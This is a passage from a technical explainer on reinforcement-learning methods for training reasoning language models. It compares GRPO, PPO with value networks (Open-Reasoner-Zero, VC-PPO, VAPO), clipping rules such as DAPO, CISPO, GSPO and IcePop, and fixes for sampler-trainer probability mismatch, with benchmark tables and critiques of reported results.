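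Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They average the loss by dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length. When they compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B with MATH questions, GRPO's responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, which saved tokens but left accuracy about the same.

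Liu and colleagues think the length bias may have contributed to R1-Zero's long responses, but their own measurements suggest that it was not the main cause. From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero, both correct and wrong answers to MATH questions became about eight times as long, whereas the bias would lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones. R1-Zero's training also may not have had the bias at all, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length.

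The length bias also occurs in PPO implementations. Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in the PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, although it is not part of PPO's objective. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied R1-Zero's method to a range of open models, instead divided by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token in a group has the same weight regardless of the length of its response.

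## Open-Reasoner-Zero, VC-PPO and VAPO: keeping the value network

DeepSeek removed the value network mainly to save memory and tuning, and in its test PPO nearly matched GRPO once lambda was 1. Three projects in early 2025 kept the value network and used it on long reasoning. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced PPO to very few parts. Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) and its successor VAPO, both from ByteDance, repaired the value network and then relied on it heavily. All three trained Qwen2.5-32B, on which DeepSeek had also tried R1-Zero's method, so comparisons with GRPO have at least a common starting point.

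### How the usual recipe collapses

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, the VC-PPO paper, begins with a failed run. The ByteDance researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples that showed where to put the reasoning and the answer. They then ran PPO with a value network copied from a reward model and a lambda of 0.95, two choices that go back to OpenAI's summarization recipe. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME problems fell to 5.6 percent.

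The check covered only the final answer, so the reward itself did not favor short responses. The researchers therefore plotted the advantages and found that earlier tokens tended to have higher ones. They attribute this to the reward model, which tends to give lower scores to unfinished text, as Hugging Face's scores for partial summaries had also shown. When a value network is copied from the reward model, its predictions initially rise over the course of a response, even if the real chance of success stays the same.

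GAE adds every rise in the prediction to a token's advantage, regardless of the token's quality. If the prediction climbs by 0.01 per token, these increases add 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to the advantage of a token far from the end, because the weights 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on add up to 20. They add 0.08 for a token with only ten such steps left.

The same predictions also encourage early stopping. Suppose the network predicts −2 near the start of a response and 0.5 near the end, and the answer is wrong either way, so the reward is −1. The advantage of the end marker is the reward minus the prediction, which is −1 − (−2) = 1 for a response that stops early and −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 for one that stops late. PPO then makes early stopping more likely.

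This bias would fade if the value network quickly learned from real outcomes, but a lambda of 0.95 prevents that. The final reward enters a token's advantage with a weight of lambda raised to the power of the distance between them:

| Distance from the reward | Lambda 0.95 | Lambda 0.99 | Lambda 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tokens | 0.085 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 200 tokens | 0.00004 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

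At 48 tokens, the length limit of the 2020 summaries, the reward still has 8.5 percent of its weight. At 1,000 tokens, the weight is so small that adding the weighted reward to an ordinary advantage in 32-bit arithmetic would not change the stored number.

The value network's training target is the advantage plus the old prediction, so the reward disappears from the target as well. Early in a long response, the network learns to match its own predictions from tens of tokens later. Those predictions are also wrong at first, and correct information takes many iterations to spread back from the end of the response, while the policy keeps changing.

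### Open-Reasoner-Zero: lambda 1 and no KL penalty

Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, avoided both problems without adding anything to PPO. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. The value network started from the same base model as the policy, with a new output layer, so it inherited nothing from a reward model. They set both lambda and gamma to 1.

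With these settings, the value network learns from the final reward $R$ at every position, and its later predictions cancel out of GAE:

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

With lambda set to 1, the value network serves only as a baseline. It makes its prediction before the policy chooses token $t$, so its errors add noise but can't bias the average update. A lower lambda also brings in predictions made after the token, and errors in those can bias the update.

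The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek had also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning inside tags, but Hu and colleagues found that the base models picked up the requested format quickly without such a reward. The main dataset had about 57,000 questions from mathematics competitions, public collections and generated logic puzzles. The team left out proofs, which exact matching could not grade, and questions that were almost always or almost never solved.

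Each round used 64 responses to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 responses in total. The policy took a single gradient step on all of them. The value network took 12 steps on the same responses, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of the policy's 10⁻⁶, because slightly outdated samples do little harm to a regression on final rewards. With one policy step per round, the clip range of 0.2 has no effect, so this version of PPO is close to REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

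The paper gives the range of the value head's random initial weights as −√5 to √5. This looks like a mistake, because such weights would produce enormous initial predictions in a network this wide. The code probably uses PyTorch's default initialization, which takes √5 as an argument but draws the weights from a far narrower range, about ±0.014 for a layer with 5,120 inputs.

Training of the 32B model ended with 100 extra steps on 13,000 hard questions, which the model had answered correctly fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. The table compares the final model with DeepSeek's GRPO run on the same base model and with DAPO, a modified GRPO that also has no value network. MATH500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

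| Model, all from Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's GRPO run | 47.0 | not reported | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DAPO, tested by Hu and colleagues | 48.3 | 37.9 | 71.8 | 16.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1 | 36.0 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

Hu and colleagues' results on AIME 2024 are about equal to DeepSeek's. They call theirs superior, but the test has only 30 problems, and their lead of 1.1 points is a third of one problem. DAPO's score on GPQA Diamond is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because the scoring code did not recognize the form of its answers. The AIME scores are the fairer comparison with DAPO, and they are also about equal.

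The claim that Open-Reasoner-Zero needed a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps is also misleading, because its steps were much larger. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the GRPO run on Qwen used 512 responses per step, a sixteenth of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 8,192. A tenth of the steps therefore means about 1.6 times as many responses. In their first release note, in February 2025, Hu, Han and colleagues had claimed to beat DeepSeek's run on GPQA Diamond in a thirtieth of the steps.

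The training also helped on other material. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the 32B model's score rose from 55.1 to 74.4 percent, above the 69.2 percent of Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Hu and colleagues also report that the recipe worked on other model families without changes to the algorithm.

### What Open-Reasoner-Zero's ablations found

In a test of about 200 steps, the reward rose quickly with lambda at 1 and much more slowly with lambda at 0.95, where response length also collapsed. The value network in this test started from a base model, so the collapse ByteDance saw doesn't depend on copying the value network from a reward model. Responses were only about 300 to 1,200 tokens long, but the table of weights shows that at this length, a lambda of 0.95 already gives the final reward almost no weight for most tokens. A lambda of 1 without a KL term in the loss also did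 better in an earlier test on a Llama 3.1 model. A gamma below 1 led the policy to end its responses early, since an early reward was then worth more.

Hu and colleagues also compared three treatments of the KL penalty on the 7B model: adding it to the reward (as in OpenAI's recipes), adding it to the loss (as in GRPO), and omitting it. Training without the penalty was the most stable, gave the best results, and removed the need to keep a reference model in memory. A year earlier, Luong and colleagues had seen accuracy fall to zero without the penalty, but their value function was a head on the policy, and they trained on the same questions hundreds of times. Dropping the penalty seems safe in a setup like Open-Reasoner-Zero's, but it may not be for PPO with checked answers in general.

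The amount of training data also mattered. Reward and response length leveled off early with the 7,500 MATH questions but kept increasing with the 57,000-question dataset.

When Hu and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO on the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero model, training broke down at around step 240. Nearly every response began to repeat itself until it hit the length limit, while the PPO run stayed stable. They attribute the difference to PPO's value network, which learns to give low values to repetitive text, whereas GRPO gives repetition in a correct answer the same credit as everything else.

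The observation about the value network may well be right, but it explains the result less directly than it seems to. With lambda at 1, a low prediction doesn't discourage the text that follows it. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 before a loop and 0.1 inside it. If the response fails, the tokens before the loop get an advantage of −0.5 and those inside it only −0.1. If it succeeds, they get 0.5 and 0.9. The low prediction only makes the advantages less noisy, by measuring each token against the reward expected at that point. That could be enough to keep a run stable. Another possible cause is GRPO's division by response length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and therefore on endless repetition. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

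### VC-PPO: training the value network first

ByteDance's fix still initialized the value network from the reward model, but corrected it before PPO began. The researchers froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the value network to predict each response's final reward, with lambda set to 1. They saved the trained value network and started every later run from it. The 2023 PPO-max recipe had also trained the value network before the policy.

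During pretraining, the value loss fell steeply at first, which the researchers attributed to the network finding the right range of numbers, and then slowly, as the network learned which tokens make success more likely. Continuing into the slow phase improved accuracy on AIME, which after 100 steps of PPO was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100, and 25.1 percent with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining caused overfitting. With pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

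*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* recommends training the value network until the value loss and the explained variance are both low, but explained variance should be high, because it rises as the network's predictions improve. Kazemnejad and colleagues had already found that even high explained variance doesn't guarantee good predictions.

### VC-PPO: one lambda for each network

Pretraining fixes the value network's poor initialization, but a lambda of 0.95 would still keep the reward from reaching the network during PPO. VC-PPO therefore also uses decoupled GAE, which computes GAE twice from the same value predictions, using a lambda of 1 for the value network's targets and a lower lambda for the policy's advantages.

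The two networks use different values of lambda because they seem to tolerate noise differently. The value network fits an average by regression, so noisy targets only slow it down. The policy gradient multiplies the noise into every update, so reducing the noise with a lower lambda can speed up learning.

It may seem wrong to train a value network under one lambda and use it under another. But lambda does not change what the network is supposed to predict, which is always the expected final reward of the current policy. It changes only how the network learns it. The way the predictions enter an advantage is clearer when GAE is written out for a response with a single reward at the end and $N$ tokens left to write, counting token $t$:

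$$A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\lambda^{n-1}\,V(s_{t+n}) \;+\; \lambda^{N-1}R \;-\; V(s_t)$$

The last term is the baseline, which can come from any network without biasing the gradient. The predictions in the sum can add bias, because they come after token $t$ and do not cancel. The VC-PPO paper therefore goes too far when it concludes from the baseline's property that an arbitrary value function adds no bias. Suppose the network wrongly adds 0.2 to its prediction whenever a response contains the word "clearly". In a long response with lambda at 0.95, nearly all of the 0.2 ends up in the advantage of that word, and PPO makes the word more likely for no good reason. With lambda at 1, the error would not have this effect.

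Decoupling itself adds no bias, but with a policy lambda below 1, the value network's remaining errors still bias the advantage estimates. Training the value network on real outcomes should reduce those errors, so decoupled GAE probably has less total bias than using a lambda of 0.95 for both the policy and the value network.

### VC-PPO's results

The researchers ran most of their tests with a context of 8,000 tokens. These are the AIME results:

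| Method | Policy lambda | Correct on one attempt | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| GRPO | none | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% | 70.0% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% | 73.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% | 66.7% |

Training with a policy lambda of 0.95 or 0.99 beat GRPO, but a lambda of 1 did worse. The value network was more than a baseline here, since the policy did better when training used the network's later predictions than when it used only the outcome.

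The paper also lists a run "without decoupled GAE". Its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those of the run with a policy lambda of 1, so the two are apparently the same run, with lambda at 1 for both networks. If so, none of these tests used a pretrained value network with lambda at 0.95 for both networks, which would have shown how much damage the decay does by itself.

With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 percent on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9. This GRPO baseline was weaker than it might have been, since DeepSeek's own GRPO run on the same base model had scored 47.0, though with different training data. Outside mathematics, GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, with 49.4 percent to 48.8, and the two were level on Codeforces programming problems. Most of the training questions were mathematical, and they included all earlier AIME competitions.

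### VAPO: a lambda that depends on length

In *VAPO*, the ByteDance team kept value pretraining and decoupled GAE and changed the policy's lambda. A fixed lambda treats all responses alike, but reasoning models write some answers in a few hundred tokens and others in many thousands. At 0.95, the errors that count toward an advantage have a total weight of 20, about 20 tokens' worth, whatever the length of the response. VAPO makes this total proportional to the length $\ell$:

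$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha\,\ell, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\,\ell}$$

The team set alpha to 0.05, so the total is 5 percent of the response length. The formula gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens. For two longer responses it works out as follows:

| Response length | Alpha × length | Lambda | Weight of the reward, 5% of the length before the end | The same with lambda fixed at 0.95 | Weight of the reward, halfway through |
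|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 50 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 tokens | 500 | 0.998 | 0.37 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00004 |

The final reward now directly affects the same small fraction of every response. Halfway through, its direct weight is negligible at either length, and at the first token it is about two billionths. The adaptive lambda averages predictions over a longer stretch of text, so a single bad prediction matters less, but the policy still relies on the value network for the first half of the response. Open-Reasoner-Zero's lambda of 1 instead links early tokens directly to the outcome. The adaptive formula would also give a negative lambda for responses under 20 tokens, which hardly matters for long reasoning.

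VAPO adds five further changes to ordinary PPO:

- **Clip-higher.** The upper limit on the probability ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.28, an idea from DAPO that leaves rare tokens more room to become likely.
- **Token-level loss.** Every token in a batch has the same weight, which avoids the division by response length that Liu and colleagues found in common PPO code.
- **Imitation of correct responses.** An extra loss term with a weight of 0.1 trains the policy to predict its own correct responses, as in ordinary supervised learning.
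- **Group sampling.** Each round uses 512 questions with 16 responses each, instead of 8,192 questions with one each.
- **No supervised examples.** Training starts directly from the Qwen2.5-32B base model.

The last point is a difference from VC-PPO's setup and not one of the seven changes that the team tested. To measure those seven, it removed them one at a time:

| Run | AIME 2024 | Loss compared with full VAPO |
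|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 | |
| Without group sampling | 55 | 5 |
| Without imitation of correct responses | 54 | 6 |
| Without token-level loss | 53 | 7 |
| Without clip-higher | 46 | 14 |
| Without length-adaptive lambda | 45 | 15 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 | 27 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 | 55 |
| DAPO | 50 | |
| DeepSeek's GRPO run | 47 | |

The repairs to the value network matter most. Without pretraining the value network, the run collapsed much as ordinary PPO did. The score drops from the seven ablations add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend on one another and no single drop measures one change's contribution. The smaller drops are also uncertain, since 5 to 7 points is about two AIME problems. The team repeated the full recipe three times, with peak scores of 60 to 61, but reports no repeats of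 the ablations.

A 15-point gain from the length-adaptive lambda is hard to reconcile with the VC-PPO experiments, where raising the policy's lambda from 0.95 to 0.99 improved the score by only 0.6 points. Responses may have been longer in the VAPO runs, which would make a fixed 0.95 more harmful. The other changes may also explain the difference.

### How good the evidence against critic-free training is

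VAPO beat DAPO by 10 points and reached DAPO's score in 60 percent as many gradient steps. This is the best result of the three projects, and it shows that PPO with a value network can lead on long reasoning. The value network may not account for the whole gain, though. VAPO shares clip-higher, the token-level loss and group sampling with DAPO, but it adds an imitation term that needs no value network and might have helped DAPO too. The scores for DAPO and DeepSeek come from their own reports, not from new runs. Comparing step counts also favors VAPO, because each of its steps includes running and training a second large network.

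In the ablations, VAPO scored 45 without the length-adaptive lambda and 46 without clip-higher, both below the critic-free DAPO. To beat DAPO, PPO therefore needed several other parts to be right at the same time, as well as a carefully pretrained value network.

Smaller comparisons of PPO and GRPO have given mixed results. Logic-RL, a project that trained on logic puzzles, found PPO with lambda and gamma at 1 clearly ahead of GRPO, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a near tie on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. After 250 steps with a 3B model, PPO had a reward of 0.567 and GRPO 0.575.

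### Where the three recipes agree

| Setting | Open-Reasoner-Zero | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network starts from | base model | reward model, then pretraining | reward model, then pretraining |
| Lambda for the value network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lambda for the policy | 1 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 1 − 1/(0.05 × length) |
| Gamma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL penalty | none | none | not stated |
| Learning rate, policy | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
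| Learning rate, value network | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Responses per policy gradient step | 8,192 | not stated | 512 |
| AIME 2024, 32B model | 48.1 | 48.8 | 60 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero, VC-PPO and VAPO all train the value network on the actual final reward and let it learn faster than the policy. None uses the reward model's scores, uncorrected, as the value network's first predictions. These choices look fairly well supported, because two teams arrived at them separately and ordinary PPO failed badly without them.

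The teams disagree about what the policy's lambda should be, but their experiments don't contradict each other. Open-Reasoner-Zero compared a lambda of 1 with 0.95, using the same lambda for both networks each time, so its poor result at 0.95 may come entirely from a badly trained value network. Only ByteDance varied the policy's lambda while keeping the value network's at 1.

Batch size may explain the rest of the disagreement over lambda. Hu and colleagues argue that a large amount of data offsets the noise from a lambda of 1, so there is no reason to accept the bias of a lower value. Each of their gradients averages 16 times as many responses as VAPO's, which cuts the variance to a sixteenth if all else is equal. With VAPO's 512 responses, the noise may be large enough that a lower lambda helps despite its bias.

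This explanation fits an extreme case in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used PPO on only four or eight problems to teach 1.5B and 7B reasoning models to reason more briefly. Training was stable with lambda below 1. With lambda at 1, training was unstable on four olympiad problems, and on four easier ones it took far more steps to shorten the responses.

None of the three projects varied batch size and the policy's lambda together, so the explanation is untested in their setups. Batch size can also affect whether PPO outperforms GRPO, since Wei and colleagues found tasks on which PPO did better than GRPO with small batches but worse with large ones.

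## What happened to the clipped update

GRPO removed PPO's value network but kept the probability ratio and its limits, usually 0.8 and 1.2. Most large reasoning recipes since 2025 still compute the ratio, but many have changed the limits, what happens when the ratio exceeds them, or which policy is used to compute the old probability.

### A higher upper limit: DAPO

A limit of 1.2 is much stricter for rare tokens than for common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip never limits its increase. If the rare token rose exactly to the limit in every round of sampling, it would need 22 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.5.

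*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, links this asymmetry to a failure in early runs. The policy's output probabilities quickly became so concentrated that it gave nearly identical responses to some questions. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits the explanation. The team raised the upper limit to 1.28, which would cut the 22 rounds to 16, but kept the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

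DAPO also drops the KL penalty and gives all tokens in a group equal weight. Its dynamic sampling discards questions whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. Finally, DAPO subtracts a penalty for long responses from the reward. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 20,480. The reward before the penalty is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens receives 0.5.

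The team added the changes one after another to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper limit | 38 |
| + penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The higher limit added only 2 points here, less than one AIME problem is worth, but removing it from VAPO lowered the score by 14 points. Its effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Dynamic sampling, which is unrelated to clipping, gave the largest gain.

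### Keeping the gradient: CISPO

Raising the limit was not enough for the Chinese company MiniMax. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, says that clipping blocked long reasoning. The base model gave low probabilities to words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a change of direction. The first update on a batch tended to push these words' ratios past the limit, and clipping then excluded them from later updates. Because MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, much of the training signal from those words was lost.

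MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits the weight of a token's gradient without removing the gradient. For each token it maximizes

$$\text{sg}\big[\min(\rho_t,\, c)\big]\; A_t\, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The symbol sg means that the software treats the bracket as a fixed number. The log-probability stays outside the bracket, so every token still contributes to the update. With a cap $c$ of 5, a ratio of 3 gives a weight of 3, and a ratio of 8 gives a weight of 5. In a test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps.

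CISPO's drawback is that it never drops a token's gradient, so the learning rate and the number of updates must be small enough to keep the policy from moving too far. When MiniMax extended its responses from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of some became garbled, and lowering the cap on the importance weight was one of the remedies.

### One ratio for a whole response: GSPO

The Qwen team at Alibaba objected to token-level ratios altogether. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that such a ratio corrects for the difference between two policies only on average over many samples, while training sees just one sampled token at each position. The ratios then mainly add noise, which accumulates over a long response. Their method, GSPO, replaces the $T$ token ratios of a response with their geometric mean:

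$$s = (\rho_1\, \rho_2 \cdots \rho_T)^{1/T}$$

PPO's clipped objective then uses $s$ in place of $\rho_t$. All tokens in a response get the same weight, and a response past the clipping limit contributes nothing to the update.

The argument about single samples seems too strong, because training also samples each response only once, and noise from individual tokens partly averages out over a large batch. Taking the $T$-th root keeps $s$ manageable, since the full product can become enormous, but $s$ is then no longer the statistically correct weight for a response.

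GSPO's limits, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, apply to the geometric mean of the token probability ratios in a response. A response of 1,000 tokens can therefore become about 1.5 times as likely before it reaches the upper limit, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times as likely.

The main practical motive for GSPO was to train mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single update changed about 10 percent of the experts that the model used for the same response, which made token ratios jump. GRPO trained properly only with Routing Replay, which records the old policy's choice of experts and makes the new policy reuse it. GSPO did not need Routing Replay and learned faster than GRPO, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

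The weights themselves may contribute little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that, in a test on the same model, removing them but keeping the clip on whole responses left the learning curves almost unchanged. This is unsurprising if the limits are as narrow as Qwen's, because most of the weights that remain after clipping are then very close to 1. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating an entire reasoning trace as one unit and proposes ratios for segments of a response instead.

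### Two probabilities for the same token

Reasoning recipes usually sample responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and with different precision, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in mixture-of-experts models, a small difference can also send a token to different experts. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average gap in probability is small but that the largest can reach 1.0, which means one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

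Preference tuning was less exposed to this problem because its responses were short. If one token in 10,000 has a severe mismatch, a 48-token summary has about a 0.5 percent chance of containing at least one such token, and a 20,000-token response has about an 86 percent chance.

PPO's clip doesn't catch the problem if the trainer recalculates the old probabilities itself, as is common. The ratio then compares the trainer with the trainer and starts at exactly 1, whatever the sampler did. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two effects. If $q_t^{\text{old}}$ is the probability with which the sampler actually drew the token, then

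$$\frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{q_t^{\text{old}}} = \frac{p_t^{\text{old}}}{q_t^{\text{old}}} \times \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

The first factor on the right is the mismatch between the programs. The second is the change in the policy since sampling, which is the only part that PPO limits.

The mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's token probabilities can stall training or make it collapse. At MiniMax, it kept the reward from growing until engineers raised the precision of the model's output layer to 32 bits, which increased the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99. *LongCat-Next* (2026) traces collapses to a few tokens, sometimes only one, with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as low as 0.01 in the trainer. For most other tokens in the same response, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001.

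A natural correction is to multiply each token's gradient by the first factor, usually with a cap. In the LongCat-Next runs, such corrections delayed the collapse by only a few steps, while filtering out the mismatched data prevented it, possibly because the factor corrects for the choice of each token but not for the text before it. If the sampler generates a token that has very low probability under the trainer, all later tokens follow text that the trainer would rarely have produced.

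### Learning from older policies

The second pressure comes from trying to keep GPUs busy. In a synchronous loop, the whole batch waits for its longest response, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long. Asynchronous systems continue generating responses while the trainer updates the policy, so the trainer learns from responses that older versions of the policy generated.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a 106-billion-parameter model. It used 44 machines for sampling and 16 for training. Whenever new weights were ready, the sampler paused, loaded them and continued its unfinished responses, so one response could contain text from several policies. The system discarded a response once it contained text from more than eight. A training step took about 1,500 seconds with these mid-response updates and more than twice as long without them.

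Older samples make token-level ratios less reliable. The correct weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues show that using a separate ratio for each token approximates this product as 1 plus the sum of the ratios' small deviations from 1. If 100 tokens each have a ratio of 1.001, the sum gives 1.1 and the product 1.105. With 10,000 such tokens, the sum gives 11 and the product about 22,000. In practice many deviations cancel, but this growing error is why long responses need the policy being trained to stay close to the one that generated them.

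They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. When they made one update per batch, training was most stable with a plain policy gradient and a correction for the mismatch. When they made several, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay. Five months earlier, the Qwen team had presented GSPO as a way to avoid Routing Replay.

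### Masking the outliers: IcePop

IcePop handles extreme tokens by removing them. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, introduces the method as an addition to GRPO. With $k_t = p_t^{\text{old}}/q_t^{\text{old}}$, it multiplies PPO's clipped objective for each token by

$$M(k_t) = \begin{cases} k_t & \text{if } 0.5 \le k_t \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

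$M$ corrects for the mismatch when $k_t$ is inside the range and excludes the token from the update otherwise. The worst LongCat-Next tokens have a $k_t$ of about 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, so IcePop would exclude them. On a 16.8-billion-parameter model, IcePop's final AIME 2025 score was about 6 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of the capped correction.

Senghaas and colleagues simplified this for INTELLECT-3 by applying $M$ to the combined ratio, $p_t^{\text{new}}/q_t^{\text{old}}$, and dropping PPO's clip. They also discarded a whole response if any of its tokens had a ratio below 0.00001. They report that runs could crash after several days without such masking.

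The next table shows how strongly three rules weight a token's gradient. It uses limits of 0.8 and 1.2 for PPO, a cap of 5 for CISPO, and INTELLECT-3's range of 0.5 to 5.

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | CISPO | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Positive | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

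PPO ignores many tokens with moderate ratios but gives a bad token with a ratio of 8 its full weight, so that the next step can reverse an accidental rise in the token's probability. If the ratio is large because the two programs disagree, there is no such rise to reverse, and the large weight amplifies an error. INTELLECT-3's rule does nearly the opposite, leaving tokens with moderate ratios alone and removing those with extreme ratios.

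### ScaleRL: the rules under equal conditions

Inventors usually test a method on their own model, which makes the results hard to compare. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing several recipes under common conditions, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model with mathematics problems. They fitted the accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems to an S-shaped curve:

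$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that training approaches. Training achieves half the gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

The researchers first changed one part at a time in a recipe similar to GRPO. CISPO and GSPO both reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO's clipped objective. Computing the output layer in 32 bits, MiniMax's fix, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing DAPO's upper clipping limit affected both its ceiling and how fast it learned. CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

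GSPO worked with a range of clipping limits once the researchers had found the right order of magnitude, about ten times Qwen's. But several of its runs suddenly diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8B model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model. Senghaas and colleagues also saw GSPO collapse in a test with samples up to eight steps old, so the stability Qwen reported may not extend to other setups.

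ScaleRL combined the best choices, including CISPO and the use of samples up to eight steps old. The researchers then reversed one choice at a time, with 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Going back to DAPO's objective changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error and lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If both runs had the same midpoint, four times the midpoint compute would bring 94 percent of the total gain with CISPO and 92 percent with DAPO. The update rule therefore mattered much less in a good recipe than in a weak one. The 32-bit output layer may be part of the reason, since it removes many of the false ratios that trigger clipping.

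Asynchronous training that sent new weights to the sampler mid-response reached a given accuracy with less compute than alternating between large batches of sampling and training. Limiting the age of samples to four steps worked as well as limiting it to eight.

### Tests and variations in 2026

No single replacement had taken over by late 2026. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still builds on DAPO's unequal clipping limits and dynamic sampling, and *Glasseek* (2026) trains search agents with an objective based on GSPO.

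*FIPO* (2026), from another Alibaba team, keeps DAPO's clip but also uses the ratio to adjust each token's advantage. The adjustment depends on how the update has changed the probabilities of later tokens, with nearer tokens counting more. On Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 accuracy peaked at 58 percent and settled at about 56, compared with 50 percent for DAPO. Training with an early version broke down near step 70, and the team stabilized it by excluding tokens with extreme ratios when calculating the adjustment.

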